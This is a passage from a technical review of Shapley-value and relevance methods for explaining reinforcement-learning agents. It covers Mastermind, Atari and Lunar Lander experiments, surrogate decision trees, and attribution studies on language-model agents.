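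2. A Shapley model receives a complete state and an action and returns the scores of all the features at once. It learns from the same weighted least-squares problem as Kernel SHAP. A final correction spreads any shortfall equally over the features so that the scores add up correctly.

Explaining outcomes requires another model, because each combination of a state and a feature subset defines a slightly different policy with its own expected return. Beechey and Şimşek train one value network that takes the state to be explained and the subset as extra inputs. The network can learn from new games played with the altered policies or from games the agent has already played. Reusing old games was faster in their test, but works only if those games cover the relevant states.

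They checked the accuracy on a version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, where exact values are available. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for all three models. An error of 0.01 would put a typical score off by about 0.1, which is large compared with scores like the car's 0.25. Errors also accumulated, so models that learned from another model's estimates were less accurate than those that learned from exact values.

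They then trained behaviour explanations for much larger versions of the game:

| Features | States (at least) | Updates for the characteristic model | Updates for the Shapley model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

The amount of training needed hardly changed, although the number of states grew several thousandfold. In a separate test on a grid world, it grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of features. The difference may arise because a trained Mastermind agent visits only a tiny fraction of the possible states. Nobody can compute exact scores for the large games, so these results show that training converges but not that the scores are correct. In one example with 36 features, the recent guesses that determined the code got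 high scores and the unused rows got scores near zero, which is at least plausible.

The explanation models need states that the current policy visits, but sometimes only records from older policies are available. In that case, Beechey and Şimşek weight each recorded step by the probability of its action under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the current policy takes the action with probability 0.8 and the old one took it with probability 0.4, the step counts double. Weighting lowered the error, but not to the level reached with fresh data. The weight compares only the probabilities of one action, so it doesn't correct for how often the old policy reached that state.

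A policy is harder to explain while it is still being trained because the correct attribution scores keep changing. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation models for value predictions alongside a DQN agent. When they updated these models only once or twice per agent update, the error jumped when the agent suddenly improved. The error stayed fairly low with 10 or 50 updates, so keeping an explanation current can take many more updates than training the agent.

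They also found a way to avoid using the characteristic model. Each training step draws a single visited state that matches the known features and uses the agent's action probability there. These values are noisy, but the noise averages out during training. On the small game, this method halved the total training time and was as accurate as using exact characteristic values. It would be harder to use in a large game, where the agent may never have visited another state that matches on most features. Beechey and Şimşek call estimating the distribution of visited states a key challenge for continuous state spaces, and they too leave user studies to later work.

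### Following relevance through training

FastSVERL's test measured how well its explanations kept up with a learning agent. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead uses changes in explanations to study how the agent learns. Its main method is LRP, applied to the last hidden layer. The researchers keep the neurons that account for 90% of the relevance, trace each one back to the input, and add up the relevance on each object over 50 fixed frames. In A2C and PPO agents, the actor and the critic share this layer, so the totals may partly reflect features the network learned for estimating value.

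In Breakout, recolouring the bricks confirmed that DQN agents depended on them. The researchers also built three versions of Pong to study the effect of rewards. The first was the normal game, and the second added another ball that earned nothing. The third kept the added ball but gave the agent an extra reward whenever that ball bounced off its paddle.

When the second ball was worthless, the agents' relevance fell mainly on the first, but some fell on the second. When the second ball earned rewards, it became the more relevant one. The researchers then ran 100 trials per agent in which the agent could reach only one ball. The agents mostly went for the ball with more relevance, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Agents that had never earned anything from the second ball still sometimes chased it, as expected from their relevance scores. Three other saliency methods gave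 the same pattern of relevance.

The behaviour matched the maps, when it could have contradicted them. But the reward changed both the relevance and the behaviour, so the match doesn't prove that relevance measures how much an agent uses an object.

The evidence from another experiment is weaker. A simulated arm with 26 muscles had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. The agents relied more on proprioception, the sense of the arm's own position, than on vision. The researchers suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were, so they trained others with buttons that moved by 10 centimetres. These agents gave the buttons significantly more relevance (p = 0.009) but scored far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4, so the extra relevance didn't come with successful use of vision. Moving the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones would test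 memorisation more directly.

### Sixteen learned features in place of pixels

Adding up relevance by object requires someone to label the objects. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses learned features instead. A convolutional network turns four stacked Atari frames into 16 numbers, few enough for Shapley values to be practical, and SHAP scores each number's contribution to the agent's action.

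Qian and colleagues also train simple surrogate models (decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression) to imitate the agent, using the states it visited and the actions it took over 1,000 games. Despite the method's name, they do not use the SHAP scores to fit these models, so the models' performance is not evidence of how good the attributions are.

The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

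| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

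The A2C agents for the two Atari games are missing because they always took the same action, which any surrogate can copy. Linear regression does badly because it predicts an action's number and rounds it, which treats action 7 as halfway between actions 6 and 8 even though the order of the numbers has no meaning.

A good return doesn't show that a surrogate is a faithful copy. Qian and colleagues measure fidelity as the share of states in which the surrogate and the agent choose the same action. For the DQN agent in Lunar Lander, the tree matched 78.0% of the actions but earned less than half the agent's return. Logistic regression matched 73.0% and earned nearly twice the agent's return, so it clearly acts differently from the agent in states that affect the return.

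The bigger problem is that the 16 Atari features have no known meaning. In one example from Ms. Pac-Man, the tree chooses action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A reader can't tell from this rule whether the agent saw a ghost, and the network that computes the features remains unexplained. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to find features with a clear meaning using vision-language models. Lunar Lander's eight features are physical quantities, so it doesn't have this problem. Vertical speed had the highest SHAP scores for all three agents there, which makes sense for a landing.

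In a study of the Ms. Pac-Man tree, fifty people answered four questions about which action the tree would choose for given feature values, then rated their trust in it. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves comprehensibility and trust, but they report the results only as charts. The task tests whether people can follow the tree, not whether they understand the agent. The participants may also have seen a different tree from the published one. Their questions gave values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, whereas the published example uses other features with thresholds of about 20 or less.

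### Language-model agents

Qian and colleagues suggest applying their approach to language models trained by reinforcement learning, with prompts as the observations and generated tokens as the actions. The choice of what to explain matters for language models too. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that Integrated Gradients gives different maps for the same model, prompt and answer, depending on which question the user is asking, because generated words also serve as inputs. The paper argues that a score has no meaning until the user specifies that question, which is close to SVERL's argument about behaviour, outcome and prediction.

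Studies of language-model agents have mostly scored units larger than words. *AgentSHAP* (2025) estimates Shapley values for an agent's tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, by sampling subsets of them. *SkillShapley* (2026) does the same for the steps of a written procedure given to an agent. Testing each subset requires running the agent again on a set of tasks, so the main difficulty is getting good estimates from few runs. Both methods take the agent as fixed, whether or not it was trained with reinforcement learning.

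*CO-GRAFT* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the total gain from reinforcement learning among the roles an agent performs. It studies agents that answer questions by searching for information, and splits their work into four roles, including reasoning, deciding whether to search again and writing the final answer. Either the model from before reinforcement learning or the trained model can perform each role, which gives 16 combinations. The characteristic function is the share of questions each combination answers exactly right.

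On one question, the answer was right in all eight combinations where the trained model wrote the final answer and wrong in the other eight, so that role gets all the credit. On another, the answer was right in only four combinations, all among the eight where the trained model decided when to search. If it also controlled one particular other role in all four, the two roles would each get half the credit.

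When a part of the agent's work is "absent" in this design, the earlier model does it instead. Researchers can therefore run every combination and measure the result, whereas hiding features would require them to guess how an agent would act on partial information. The scores show which part of the agent's work improved, but they don't identify which words in a prompt or search result the agent relied on.

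*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks features inside a model during training, much as the Atari study tracked relevance on objects. The features that grew stronger as the reward rose mostly responded to paragraph breaks, line breaks and the boundaries between reasoning steps. In separate tests, training on one set of mathematics problems raised strict accuracy on another set by 13 percentage points, but lenient accuracy by only 3. Most of the improvement that carried over therefore came from a format that made answers easier to extract, not from better reasoning, which is consistent with the feature results. The training runs were short, so the finding may not apply to the much longer runs used for leading models.

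Researchers can also train a model to provide its own attributions. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models to report which information supplied with a question influenced their answers. Researchers can check these reports by running the model again without the information.

Other researchers use Shapley values to improve agents or to study teams. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses them during training to divide the reward within a system of several language-model agents. In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues credit agents for the effect of their actions on teammates. The formula is the same as in SVERL, but the players are agents or their actions instead of input features.
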